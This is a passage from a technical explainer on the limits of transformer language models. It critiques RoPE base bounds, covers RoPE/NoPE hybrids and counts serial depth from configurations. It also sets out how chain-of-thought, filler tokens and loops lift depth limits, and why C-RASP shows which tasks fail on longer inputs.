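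| Mistral v0.2 | 32 | 32k | 1 million | 640,000 | 579,145 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 60 | 128k | about 400,000 | 7.8 million | 3.17 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61 | 128k | about 6.4 million | 7.8 million | 3.20 million |

Liu calls the bound a necessary condition, but Llama 2 works at 4,000 tokens with a seventh of the base it requires. Liu describes such models as "marginal but operational" and points out that Llama 2 did badly when the relevant fact was in the middle of its input. That doesn't fit the theory very well, because if coherence decays with distance, the model should do worst on facts at the beginning.

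Liu's strongest practical evidence is that developers extended Llama 2 to 32,000 tokens by raising its base to about 500,000. But by Liu's formula, a 32-layer model needs a base of 579,145 at that length, so this successful extension would also count as unstable. The two minimums also give conflicting results for DeepSeek-V3. Liu ran no new tests on language models to settle such cases, and inferred the DeepSeek bases from published settings.

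The treatment of depth is the weakest step. RoPE rotates queries and keys only to compute the attention weights. It doesn't rotate the values that a layer passes upward, so the angle doesn't carry over to the next layer. Errors may still build up with depth, but multiplying by the same cosine once per layer is an assumption that needs to be checked on a trained model.

Liu also derives an upper bound. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and a very large base makes the slowest pair turn by a tiny amount per token. Liu requires this amount to exceed the machine epsilon, the relative gap between neighbouring numbers near one:

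b < 1 / ε_machine

With 32-bit numbers, the base can be at most about 8.4 million. By the lower bound, a 96-layer model reading a million tokens would need a base of at least 32 million, so Liu concludes that no base would work for it.

Qwen2.5-Turbo and a Hugging Face configuration for a 7B version that accepts 1,010,000 tokens both use a base b of 10 million. This appears to exceed the ceiling only because Liu rounds the speed of the slowest pair to 1/b. With a head size of 128, the exact speed is 1.29 × 10⁻⁷ radians per token, just above the machine epsilon of 1.19 × 10⁻⁷.

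A bigger problem is that the reasoning behind the ceiling treats software as adding a tiny angle to a large position number, where rounding would erase it. Software normally multiplies the position by the speed, and a 32-bit product keeps about seven significant digits however small it is. Precision does matter if the code computes angles in a coarser format. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, Liu's rule would cap the base at 128, below the base of every model in the table. An inspector should therefore check which format the code uses for the angles.

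### Stable meaning against exact position

In *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*, Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads that use rotary position embeddings (RoPE). They proved that if a head prefers one key to another at one distance, the probability that it prefers the other key at a different distance approaches one half as texts grow. The preference for near tokens over far ones decays in the same way. A larger RoPE base helps the head tell tokens apart but makes positions harder to distinguish.

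That proof relies on simplifying assumptions about the query and key vectors. In September 2026, Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, replaced them with bounds that apply to vectors taken from a trained model. They define two failures:

- *Semantic reversal* occurs when a change of distance alone makes the wrong key score higher than the right one.
- *Positional insensitivity* occurs when moving a key by one token changes its score by less than a chosen amount ζ, relative to the overall strength of the score's components.

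A small example shows why the two conflict. Suppose the right key's lead over the wrong one has a slow part of strength 1 and a fast part of strength a:

D(m) = cos(m θ) + a cos(m)

where θ is very small. In a short text the slow part stays close to 1. If a is 0.5, the lead never falls much below 0.5, and the right key always wins. If a is 2, the wrong key wins at about a third of distances. If a is 0, the order is perfectly stable, but the lead barely changes from one position to the next, so it carries almost no information about exact position.

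In a short text, a value of 0.5 satisfies both requirements. In a longer text, the slow part shrinks with distance, reaching zero after a quarter turn. Around that distance, the fast part determines the order, and the wrong key scores highest about half the time for any a above zero. In a head of size 128, the slowest pair makes a quarter turn in about 13,600 tokens with base 10,000 and about 1.27 million tokens with base 1,000,000.

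Wu and colleagues' theorem generalizes this to all the pairs. For a text of M tokens, it counts a pair as fast if it turns often enough within M for its contribution to behave like random noise. Let r be the share of the score's strength that comes from fast pairs. Keeping neighbouring positions distinguishable requires

r ≥ (ζ − c/M) / R

where c and R depend on the base, the number of pairs and the error the analyst tolerates. As M grows, c/M shrinks and the required share rises. More fast rotation means more noise in the comparison, which raises the lower bound on how often reversals happen. Past some length M_max, the comparison must either reverse more often than the analyst allows or lose its sensitivity to single-token shifts.

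The analyst can't determine M_max from the configuration alone. It requires recording queries and keys from the trained model, choosing ζ and an acceptable rate of reversal, and checking at each length that the scores over all distances are close enough to a bell curve. If the fit is poor, the theorem may give no limit. A length below M_max isn't guaranteed to be safe. The result also covers only one comparison in one head, while a model has many heads and can use some for content and others for position.

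The experiments tested the diagnosis more than the length limit. Wu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 49 task settings, then used the queries and keys from those runs to calculate how scores would change with distance. Reasoning tasks were relatively more prone to reversal, and tasks that retrieve one of several similar items were more prone to insensitivity. The two models' task rankings had a correlation of 0.66, but three tasks that ask for the item next to a target were the top three for Qwen and ranked between 34th and 38th for Llama.

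They then weakened, froze or strengthened the fast pairs in selected heads, as the diagnosis suggested. Accuracy rose by up to 20 percentage points in Qwen and 25 in Llama. These figures come from the best of several candidate strengths, which were chosen and tested on the same examples, so they overstate the gain an operator should expect. Even with the strengths chosen this way, about a third of the settings didn't improve.

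### A prediction that used the wrong base

Wang, Min and Zou's *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) appears to show RoPE arithmetic predicting a real failure. They gave Qwen2.5-7B questions about texts of different lengths, and its average score fell from 0.56 to 0.30 at about 43% of its 131,072-token maximum context. They report that RoPE's period predicts a drop at 49%, and they take the agreement as validation of the theory.

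The calculation assumes a base of 10,000, which the paper calls typical for 7B models. That gives a period of 2π × 10,000 = 62,832 tokens, or about 49% of the context. But the technical report gives the base as 1,000,000, and the copied configuration has the same value. With the correct base and head size, the longest period is about 5.06 million tokens, almost 39 times the maximum context, so the theory predicts no drop within that context.

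The 49% figure doesn't follow from the paper's own formula either. The formula sets the threshold at 0.4 to 0.5 times the period, which gives 19–24% of the context even with the wrong base. The 49% figure leaves out this factor.

The observed 43% is also less informative than it looks. Four of the five methods Wang and colleagues used to locate the drop searched for performance peaks only between 30% and 60% of the context, so any threshold they found was likely to be fairly close to 49%. Using whole stories as the long texts avoided cutting or padding, but longer stories may be harder for reasons unrelated to position encoding.

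This is a retrodiction, because there is no record of the prediction from before the test. It also used the wrong value for the base, and the correct value would have given a different forecast.

Another formula could produce a similar coincidence. Liu's lower bound, applied to Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers and base of 1,000,000, gives these limits:

| Threshold ε | Longest stable text | Share of 131,072 tokens |
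|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 26,800 tokens | 20% |
| 0.95 | about 60,500 | 46% |
| 0.90 | about 86,700 | 66% |

The middle row is close to the observed 43%, and 0.95 is the value Liu uses for other models. But Liu does not settle which threshold is best, and the choice changes the limit by a factor of three. YaRN would change it too. A real forecast would have to fix both the threshold and the YaRN setting before the test.

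A better experiment for this model uses its training length. A forecaster could predict that accuracy will start to fall soon after 32,768 tokens with YaRN off and at a much greater length with it on, then test both settings on the same texts. If accuracy drops at the same length in both, unfamiliar angles are probably not the cause.

### Mixing RoPE and NoPE layers

A layer without position encoding has no angles that could become unfamiliar. The model can still learn position because each token attends only to the tokens before it. Some developers therefore remove RoPE from the layers that attend to the whole text. Jamba and Kimi K3 both omit it from these layers, according to *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026).

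In that October 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues trained hybrids of 376 million to 1 billion parameters on texts of 4,096 tokens, with some checks at 3 billion parameters. Models that mixed RoPE and NoPE had a lower prediction error than RoPE-only models even within the training length. To run the hybrids on longer texts without more training, they limited the RoPE attention to the latest 4,096 tokens, so that it covered only distances seen in training. They also countered attention dispersion in the NoPE layers with a logarithmic scaling much like scalable softmax. Together, these changes worked much better than Dynamic NTK, a standard method that rescales the rotations.

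Of the three RoPE-to-NoPE ratios tested (3:1, 1:1 and 1:3), 3:1 did best in most cases. The attention patterns may explain this. NoPE heads were more likely to include the target among the tokens they attended to most, but they also spread their attention widely and picked up irrelevant text, while RoPE heads were more focused. Adding random noise to the RoPE heads hurt long-text performance more than adding it to the NoPE heads, so retrieval evidently depends on both.

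The same approach worked for hybrids whose other layers use a running memory. These layers have no rotations, but their decay gives them an implicit sense of distance. The table shows accuracy on a needle test for a 776-million-parameter hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and NoPE layers:

| Change at test time | 4k tokens | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Score scaling only | 99% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
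| Window only | 99% | 96% | 92% | 53% |
| Both | 99% | 99% | 99% | 90% |

On an easier needle test, the unmodified model still scored 99% at 64,000 tokens. Anyone who ran only that test would have missed the collapse that begins at 16,000 tokens.

Further training changes the ranking of designs. Among models trained only on short texts, hybrids with short windows handled long texts best. After additional training on texts of 32,000 tokens, hybrids with recurrent layers did better. Enlarging the short windows to 2,048 tokens during this additional training closed part of the gap. Two models with the same layer pattern can therefore fail at different lengths, depending on a training schedule that the configuration may not record. Liu and colleagues tested only pretrained models, so the exact lengths they found may not apply to a large chat model.

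For a hybrid model, an inspector should list which layers use RoPE and how far each can attend. If every RoPE layer has a window shorter than the training length, unfamiliar rotation angles can't be the cause of a long-text failure. Gemma 4 31B meets this condition in its local layers but not necessarily in its global ones, which also use RoPE. A model without RoPE can still have a position failure, as the unmodified Gated DeltaNet hybrid did at four times its training length.

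## Working out how many steps fit into one forward pass

A short prompt that attention and position encoding handle easily can still ask for more steps than a model can take before it answers. Suppose a prompt describes eight lockers, each holding the key to another:

A → F, B → D, C → H, D → G, E → B, F → C, G → A, H → E

The question is then which key you have after starting at locker A and opening four lockers in a row. Locker A holds the key to F, F holds the key to C, C the key to H, and H the key to E, so the answer is E.

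Attention can do each of these lookups. A query for F matches the entry for locker F and returns C. But the model can't form that query until an earlier layer has retrieved F from the entry for A, so each lookup has to happen in a later layer than the one before it. A 60-layer model that follows the chain this way and has to answer immediately can make at most 60 lookups.

There is a faster method, called doubling. All eight entries work at the same time, and each one finds out where its own chain leads:

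| Lockers opened | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | D | H | G | B | C | A | E |
| 2 | C | G | E | A | D | H | F | B |
| 4 | E | F | D | C | A | B | H | G |

We fill in each entry of a new row by looking up the result for the locker reached so far. Two steps from A lead to C, and two steps from C lead to E, so four steps from A lead to E. Each round doubles the distance, so ten rounds cover 1,024 steps, and k steps need about log₂ k rounds.

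Doubling is harder for models that write text, because each token can attend only to what comes before it. If the entry for F comes after the entry for A, A's entry can't attend to it. Blank tokens after the list can help, since they can attend to all of it.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Even with doubling, longer chains need more rounds, but the number of layers is fixed. Theorists study this limit with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each output 0 or 1. *TC0* is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth (the longest path from input to output) stays constant however long the input gets. The number of gates can grow no faster than some power of the input length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.

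Kolaitis and Sengupta survey the proofs that one forward pass stays within TC0. The basic argument is to replace each part of a layer with a small circuit that does the same calculation. Majority gates allow a constant-depth circuit to compute attention's averages over the whole text. Since the number of layers is fixed, the stacked circuits also have constant depth. The proofs usually let the number of bits per value grow with the logarithm of the text length, which is 18 at Gemma 4 31B's maximum input. If the number of bits doesn't grow, the model can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates.

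Under standard conjectures, TC0 excludes two tasks that resemble everyday reasoning. The first is tracking permutations of five objects, such as working out where five cups end up after a long series of shuffles. This task is outside TC0 unless TC0 equals NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. The second is graph reachability, such as deciding whether a network of one-way streets allows you to drive from one place to another. It is outside TC0 unless TC0 equals NL, a class of problems that need very little memory.

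When Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote their survey in August 2026, nobody had proved that these classes differ. Nobody even knew whether TC0 contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

AI systems then settled several famous questions in the same field. *Open No More* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October, including a proof that random choices give no extra power to machines with logarithmic memory. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the release's computer-science papers, lists no proof that TC0 is equal to or different from NC1 or NL. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, according to the same blog's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). This result is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and doesn't settle the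 conjectures about TC0 either.

These results refute neither conjecture, but the fact that they are widely believed is now weaker evidence for them. Researchers had derived many other hardness results from the exponential-time hypothesis, introduced in 1999. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes OpenAI's October 2026 proof that the hypothesis is false.

The larger problem is that forecasters can't use the TC0 bound to predict whether a 60-layer model will fail to track the cups after 20 shuffles or after 20,000. The bound concerns inputs that grow without limit, while a real model accepts inputs only up to a fixed length, and TC0 allows any constant depth.

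### A limit that doesn't need a conjecture

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) showed that a single layer can't reliably combine two lookups, as in finding the birth date of Chopin's father, when the tables are large enough. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024), Chen, Peng and Wu then extended this kind of result to deeper models without relying on any conjecture.

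Their task is a chain of L lookups that prevents doubling. In the locker example, each locker would hold seven keys, one for each day of the week, and the prompt would list the days only at the end. The model couldn't combine the entries' results in advance, because the days that determine which keys to use aren't available at those positions. The lookup tables also appear in reverse order, with the one needed last at the start.

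Let H be the number of attention heads, d the size of each head, p the number of bits per value and n the length of the prompt. A model with L layers can't solve the task for L lookups if

H d p ≤ n^(1 / 2^(4L))

A very small model can solve the task with L + 1 layers. A model with L layers can solve it only if its width grows as a power of the prompt length.

The proof treats each layer as a round of messages between blocks of text. A block receives messages only from earlier blocks, and the size of the messages depends on H, d and p. Chen and colleagues show that after every round, many versions of the early tables produce the same messages. If this is still true after L rounds, the last token receives the same information for two tables that require different answers, so the model gets at least one of them wrong.

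The theorem rules out almost nothing for the models people use. A typical model with 32 heads of size 128 and 16-bit numbers has H d p = 65,536, or 2¹⁶. With one layer, the condition holds only once n reaches 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ tokens. With two layers, n must reach 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. The theorem does show that one extra layer can replace an enormous amount of width on some tasks.

The result depends on tokens being unable to attend to later tokens. In a model where every token can attend to the whole prompt, doubling works again, and the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of L.

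### How many layers a given length needs

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, related a model's number of layers to input lengths that occur in practice. They studied regular languages, which cover any yes-or-no task a program can do by reading the input once and tracking which of a fixed number of states it is in. Tracking five shuffled cups fits this description because the cups have only 120 possible arrangements.

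Doubling works here too. Instead of applying the shuffles one at a time, a model can combine neighbouring pairs of shuffles into single ones, then combine those pairs, and so on. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that for any regular language and any length n, some setting of the weights solves the task with

4 ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. They also derived a formula for reachability in a graph with n points, which needs 18 + 2 ⌈log₂ n⌉ layers. These are the longest inputs the two formulas guarantee:

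| Layers | Regular language | Reachability |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 tokens | 128 points |
| 60 | 8,192 tokens | about 2.1 million points |
| 80 | 262,144 tokens | about 2.1 billion points |

The paper's introduction gives 107 tokens for 32 layers, but that figure leaves out the rounding.

The reachability column overstates what a model can do, because the construction needs n² tokens to describe a graph of n points and another n³ blank tokens as working space. An input limit of 262,144 tokens therefore allows at most 63 points, however many layers the model has. Some of the construction's attention heads must also read later tokens, which ordinary text-generating models don't allow.

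Both formulas assume that attention goes entirely to the tokens with the highest score, so they leave out attention dispersion. They guarantee only that suitable weights exist. A better construction might handle longer inputs, and training might never find suitable weights.

To see what models learn in training, Merrill and Sabharwal trained them on a version of the cup-shuffling task. Each input was a list of shuffles drawn from the 60 even permutations of five objects, and at every token the model had to give the combined effect of all the shuffles so far. Each model trained on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 tokens. The researchers recorded the furthest position at which accuracy was still at least 95% and kept the best run for each model size.

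With the width fixed at 512, the number of layers d needed for length n followed

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

The logarithm has base 2, so doubling the length took 4.8 more layers. This is close to the 4 in the theoretical formula. With the depth fixed at 6 layers, the length a model of width w could handle followed

n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7

so doubling the width added only about 7 tokens. These are the lengths that the first fit gives at width 512:

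| Layers | Length at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 6 | 23 |
| 12 | 55 |
| 18 | 132 |
| 24 | 313 |

Both fits give 23 tokens for 6 layers and a width of 512, where they overlap. By the second fit, a 6-layer model would need a width of nearly 700 trillion to reach 313 tokens.

The theory predicted the shape of both curves, and Merrill and Sabharwal fitted the parameters to the results afterwards. The agreement is impressive, but the fits use seven depths and four widths and might not hold outside that range. Under the depth formula, a 30-layer model of width 512 with the same training should reach about 745 tokens.

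That forecast wouldn't apply to a chatbot, because these models were trained on a single task with a correct answer provided at every token. The experiment shows what a given number of layers can learn to do under nearly ideal conditions.

### Counting operations from the configuration

A different approach counts every operation in a forward pass. *Serial depth* is the longest chain of dependent operations that a model can perform before it writes a token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives a way to calculate an upper bound on it.

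Each operation may use at most two numbers. Multiplying many pairs of numbers counts as one step, because the multiplications can happen in parallel. Adding n numbers takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ steps, since each step can only add them in pairs. Applying a simple function to a single number, such as replacing negative values with zero, takes one step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output:

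1. The first hidden layer multiplies (1 step) and applies a function (1 step), for a total of 2.
2. The second multiplies (1), adds four numbers (2) and applies a function (1), for a total of 4.
3. The output multiplies (1) and adds four numbers (2), for a total of 3.

The serial depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The same rules give these bounds for Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 models, where T is the length of the text in tokens:

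| Model | Layers | Formula | At maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The first term of each formula comes to 168 to 183 operations per layer. The coefficient of log₂ T is twice the number of global layers, presumably because full attention sums over the whole text twice, once for the softmax denominator and once for the weighted average. Gemma 4 31B has a similar design, with 60 layers, 10 of them global. At 183 operations per layer and a maximum of 2¹⁸ tokens, its bound should be about 60 × 183 + 20 × 18, or roughly 11,300.

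Most of the 11,300 operations are bookkeeping rather than reasoning steps. For example, comparing two vectors of 5,376 entries takes one step to multiply the entries and 13 to add up the results. One lookup in the locker puzzle uses a whole layer, so the 11,300 operations allow only 60 lookups in a row.

The figure is also only an upper bound. Serial depth is the depth of the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function as the model. Finding that circuit is generally impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the steps in the model's own design instead. If a model's weights are all zero, its output never depends on the input, but it would still get the same figure as a trained model with the same architecture.

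The measure is more useful for comparing designs. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that developers can determine it before training starts. They found that their version of the measure closely tracks the number of layers across open models and has grown slowly in recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, in one of the few usable disclosures about the depth of closed models, as saying that the computation depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

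Recurrent layers can fit more sequential steps into one forward pass, because each token's result may depend on the result for the token before it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound for such models grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas the bound for attention grows only with its logarithm. Not every recurrent layer gains depth this way. The final state of simple linear attention, for example, is a weighted sum, which a circuit can compute for T tokens in about log₂ T rounds of addition.

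### What trained models manage without written steps

Nothing in these results prevents a model with 30 or more layers from combining two facts from a short prompt, but in practice many models can't. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text. One seven-sentence test gave the birth years of three people, then said that each of three others was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model had to immediately give the birth year of one of the second three.

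Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. Almost every model scored within five points of that, and only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%. If a model either solves a question or guesses, a score of 50% means it solves about a quarter of them. Most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed in 500 tokens of unrelated text. When the prompt stated the birth year directly and had no added text, all the models scored at least 99.1%.

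The 8-billion-parameter models have 32 layers, and two lookups need only a few, so the failure comes from difficulty learning the skill rather than from lack of depth. Merrill and Sabharwal's 24-layer models combined hundreds of shuffles after practising nothing else, while general text evidently gave Allen-Zhu's models too little practice at combining two statements. Hybrids of attention and recurrent layers didn't do reliably better. These were all base models, without the additional training that developers give to chatbots, and larger models may well learn the skill.

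It also matters whether the training text has already combined facts about the same people. In Karmim, Martí and colleagues' *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), small models learned the biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The training text gave single facts about everyone, but for only one group of them did it also include combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend, without naming the friend.

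Karmim and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on questions about some of the people in the first group. When asked two-step questions about other people in that group, a GPT-2 model answered up to 76% correctly and a Llama-style model up to 78%. Both scored 1–2% on the second group, although they could often recall the single facts. Accuracy on three-step questions was close to zero for both groups. Naming the friend in every combined fact didn't help unless the training text also included versions that left the name out.

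The models had at most 774 million parameters and the people were invented, so the exact figures won't apply to a large chatbot. But the contrast suggests that, with written reasoning off, a model should combine facts about celebrities more successfully than equally well-learned facts about people its training text described only one fact at a time. The model's configuration doesn't show which people those are.

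Counting steps can also predict failures that don't happen. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, had models memorize the connections in a large graph made of many separate paths from one central point. Given a path's endpoint, the models had to write out the whole route from the centre. Choosing the first point after the centre seems to require following the whole path back from the endpoint.

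The models succeeded on very large graphs, even for routes they had never seen in full. Training had placed the embeddings of points on the same path close together, so a model could choose the right first move by comparing distances, without retracing the path. Earlier models had failed at this task even on small graphs when the graph was in the prompt rather than in the weights. The evidence comes from artificial graphs, and the training included many examples of complete routes. Even so, a forecast that counts steps should specify whether the facts are in the prompt or in the weights.

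Much larger models can combine some facts in a single pass. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, asked DeepSeek V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, for the last letter of names that it first had to work out, such as the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. It was right 61% of the time without any written steps. When it had to add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, it was right only 21% of the time. Both tasks are short and DeepSeek V3 has 61 layers, so the number of layers doesn't help predict this gap.

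### How written reasoning lifts the bound

Written reasoning lifts the bound because each token the model writes carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom layer of the next pass. In the locker puzzle, the model can write "F", look up F in the next pass and write "C", and continue for as long as it needs. Chen and colleagues proved that with L written steps, a small one-layer model can solve the task that an L-layer model can't solve when it answers immediately.

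The gain depends on how many steps the model writes. For an input of length n, Kolaitis and Sengupta list these results, which assume that the number of bits per value grows with log n:

| Written steps | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | At most what a standard machine can solve in time proportional to n² |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
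| Unlimited | Anything a computer can solve |

The proofs show that the model can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical description of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. At each step, the model writes down the machine's state, the symbol the machine writes and the direction it moves. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the model adds up the past moves, finds the last time the machine was at that position, and reads what the machine wrote there.

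The first row of the table means a brief chain of thought may not be enough. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, log₂ n is about 10. The result concerns how the number of steps grows, so it doesn't prove that 10 written tokens are useless for any particular question. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* also shows that for repeated lookups, the number of written steps must grow at least as fast as the square root of the problem size.

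Written steps also carry little information. A token from Gemma 4 31B's vocabulary of 262,144 entries can convey at most 18 bits, while the model's internal vector at each position has 5,376 numbers. If a problem requires keeping track of a lot at once, the model has to write a lot down. The theorems assume that the model does every step correctly, but a real model can make a mistake at any step.

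### Filler tokens and loops

Some models also improve when the tokens between question and answer have no content at all. Brauer and colleagues added dots, counting sequences or the alphabet there and measured accuracy without written reasoning:

| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler | DeepSeek V3, filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Kimi K2, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to a recalled one | 54% | 72% | – | – |
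| Add two recalled numbers | 21% | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| Give the last letter of a recalled name | 61% | 70% | 69% | 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% | 61% | 18% | 36% |

They also cite an earlier result in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18% to 34%.

Filler gives the model more positions where it can work in parallel, but no more layers. Unlike written reasoning, it doesn't carry results from the top layer back to the bottom. Merrill and Sabharwal treat blank tokens as a kind of width, and they show that a fixed-depth model stays within TC0 when the number of blank tokens grows as a power of n. The gains in the table therefore mean that the models weren't fully using their depth without filler.

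Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected, since those positions can't attend to the question. The effect also varies between models. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition. A forecast for a model with reasoning off should therefore specify the whole prompt, including any text the product inserts after the user's question.

Looped models run the same block of layers several times before writing a token, so they can take more steps than the number of layers in the configuration suggests. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a single model can recognize a regular language on inputs of any length n if it repeats a block of 8 layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and then runs 9 final layers. At that depth, a model probably still couldn't solve some problems that written reasoning can handle, such as working out the output of an arbitrary circuit.

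Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, trained looped models with fewer than a million parameters in the loop and varied how many times the loop ran. On graph reachability, accuracy stayed at chance until the loop ran as many times as there were connections to follow, then jumped to nearly perfect. It also held up on longer paths than those in training, where ordinary models mostly failed. The threshold was sharp because each point in the graph could attend only to its neighbours, so information moved one connection per loop and the distance it covered could not double each time. On plain-text puzzles, which had no such restriction, accuracy rose gradually and levelled off lower.

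Evidence from language models is more mixed. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison between a 12-layer block run twice and an ordinary model with 24 separate layers, both trained on 250 billion tokens. The looped model averaged 34.3% on maths word problems, against 29.3% for the ordinary one, but was worse at predicting text. Le and colleagues also qualify a well-known proof that m loops can replace m written steps. The looped model in that proof has m extra token positions, a wider internal vector and more attention heads, so the loops alone don't account for the result.

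An inspector can find the maximum number of lookups a looped model can do in a row by multiplying the layers in the repeated block by the number of loops, then adding the layers outside the block. A 12-layer block allows up to 24 lookups when run twice and 48 when run four times. Some designs let the operator change the number of loops after training, or stop looping early on questions that seem easy, so the forecast must also specify the loop count and any early stopping.

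## Deciding from theory which tasks will fail on longer inputs

A model can have enough layers for a task and still fail on inputs longer than those it trained on. A well-known example is parity, the question of whether a list of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. Parity lies inside TC0, so the bound on a single forward pass doesn't rule it out, yet transformers that learn it on short lists usually fail on longer ones. Transformers that learn majority, whether a list has at least as many 1s as 0s, do well on longer lists, even though the task looks about as hard. One way to tell such tasks apart in advance is to try writing each as a program in C-RASP, a small language.

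### Programs made of counts

Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced C-RASP in 2024. Each line of a C-RASP program gives every position in the text either a whole number or a true-or-false value. A line can check which token is at the position, combine true-or-false values with "and" and "not", or add, subtract and compare numbers. Only one operation, prefix counting, moves information between positions. It gives position i the number of positions up to and including i where an earlier line of the program is true. The program's answer is the value of its last line at the last position.

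Majority needs three lines, where #[j ≤ i] means "the number of positions j up to i where":

A(i) = #[j ≤ i] token j is 1

B(i) = #[j ≤ i] token j is 0

M(i) = A(i) ≥ B(i)

On the list 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the program gives these values:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| M | true | true | false | true | true |

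Attention can easily determine whether a sequence has more 1s or 0s. If a head gives every token the same score, it takes a plain average. For example, if the first five tokens are three 1s and two 0s, the average at position 5 gives shares of 60% and 40%. Comparing the shares gives the same result as comparing the counts, at any length.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adds information about position. In this version, a line of a program can also look a fixed distance back, for example at the previous token, or check whether a position's number is a multiple of some fixed number. To find out whether a text contains "ab", a program can mark every b that comes directly after an a, count the marks and check that there is at least one.

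### Why parity has no program

When a program that uses no information about position runs on a text of only 1s, any line that checks the token has the same value at every position. A count of that line therefore either rises by one at each position or stays at zero. When the program compares two sums of such counts, the one that grows faster eventually stays ahead, and if they grow at the same rate, the gap between them stays constant. Either way, the result of the comparison stops changing after some position. Later counts of that result therefore also end up either rising steadily or staying constant, so the same argument applies to any comparison that uses them. The whole program gives the same answer for every sufficiently long text of 1s, but the correct answer changes with each additional 1.

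Checking whether a position is even solves the problem for this text, because the number of 1s equals the position number. The check fails when the text also contains 0s. Suppose the 1s are evenly spaced, the gaps between them are longer than the program's look-back range, and the spacing is a multiple of every modulus the program uses to check positions. Every 1 then has the same surroundings and the same remainder for each modulus, so the original argument applies again.

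### First and last occurrences

Suppose a log reads "door open, lamp on, door shut, lamp off", and the question is which word followed the first "door". A program can mark the first "door", because the count of "door" up to that point is one, and then find the word whose previous token has that mark.

No program can find what followed the last "door". Each position can count what came before it, but it can't check whether another "door" comes later. The final position can count everything, but simple counts don't record order, so one "door open" and one "door shut" give the same counts whichever came last.

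More elaborate counts don't help either. A program that could tell at every position whether the latest door entry was "open" would need only one more line to detect two "open" entries in a row, however much unrelated text lay between them. Andreas Krebs proved in 2008 that a related logic can't detect such pairs, and Huang and colleagues extended the proof to C-RASP.

A different argument rules out copying arbitrary text. If a text is cut in half, everything the second half needs from the first has to fit into a fixed number of totals, and a total over N tokens takes about log₂ N bits. A program with 20 such totals could carry about 200 bits from 1,000 tokens, but copying 1,000 random 0s and 1s requires 1,000 bits. A bigger program also fails, but at a longer length. Adding long numbers is ruled out too, since adding zero to a number amounts to copying it. A program can copy text in which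 no token repeats, because each token then has only one possible successor.

Transformers are expressive enough to do all these tasks at any given length, but they lack a single solution that works at every length.

### What the theorem guarantees

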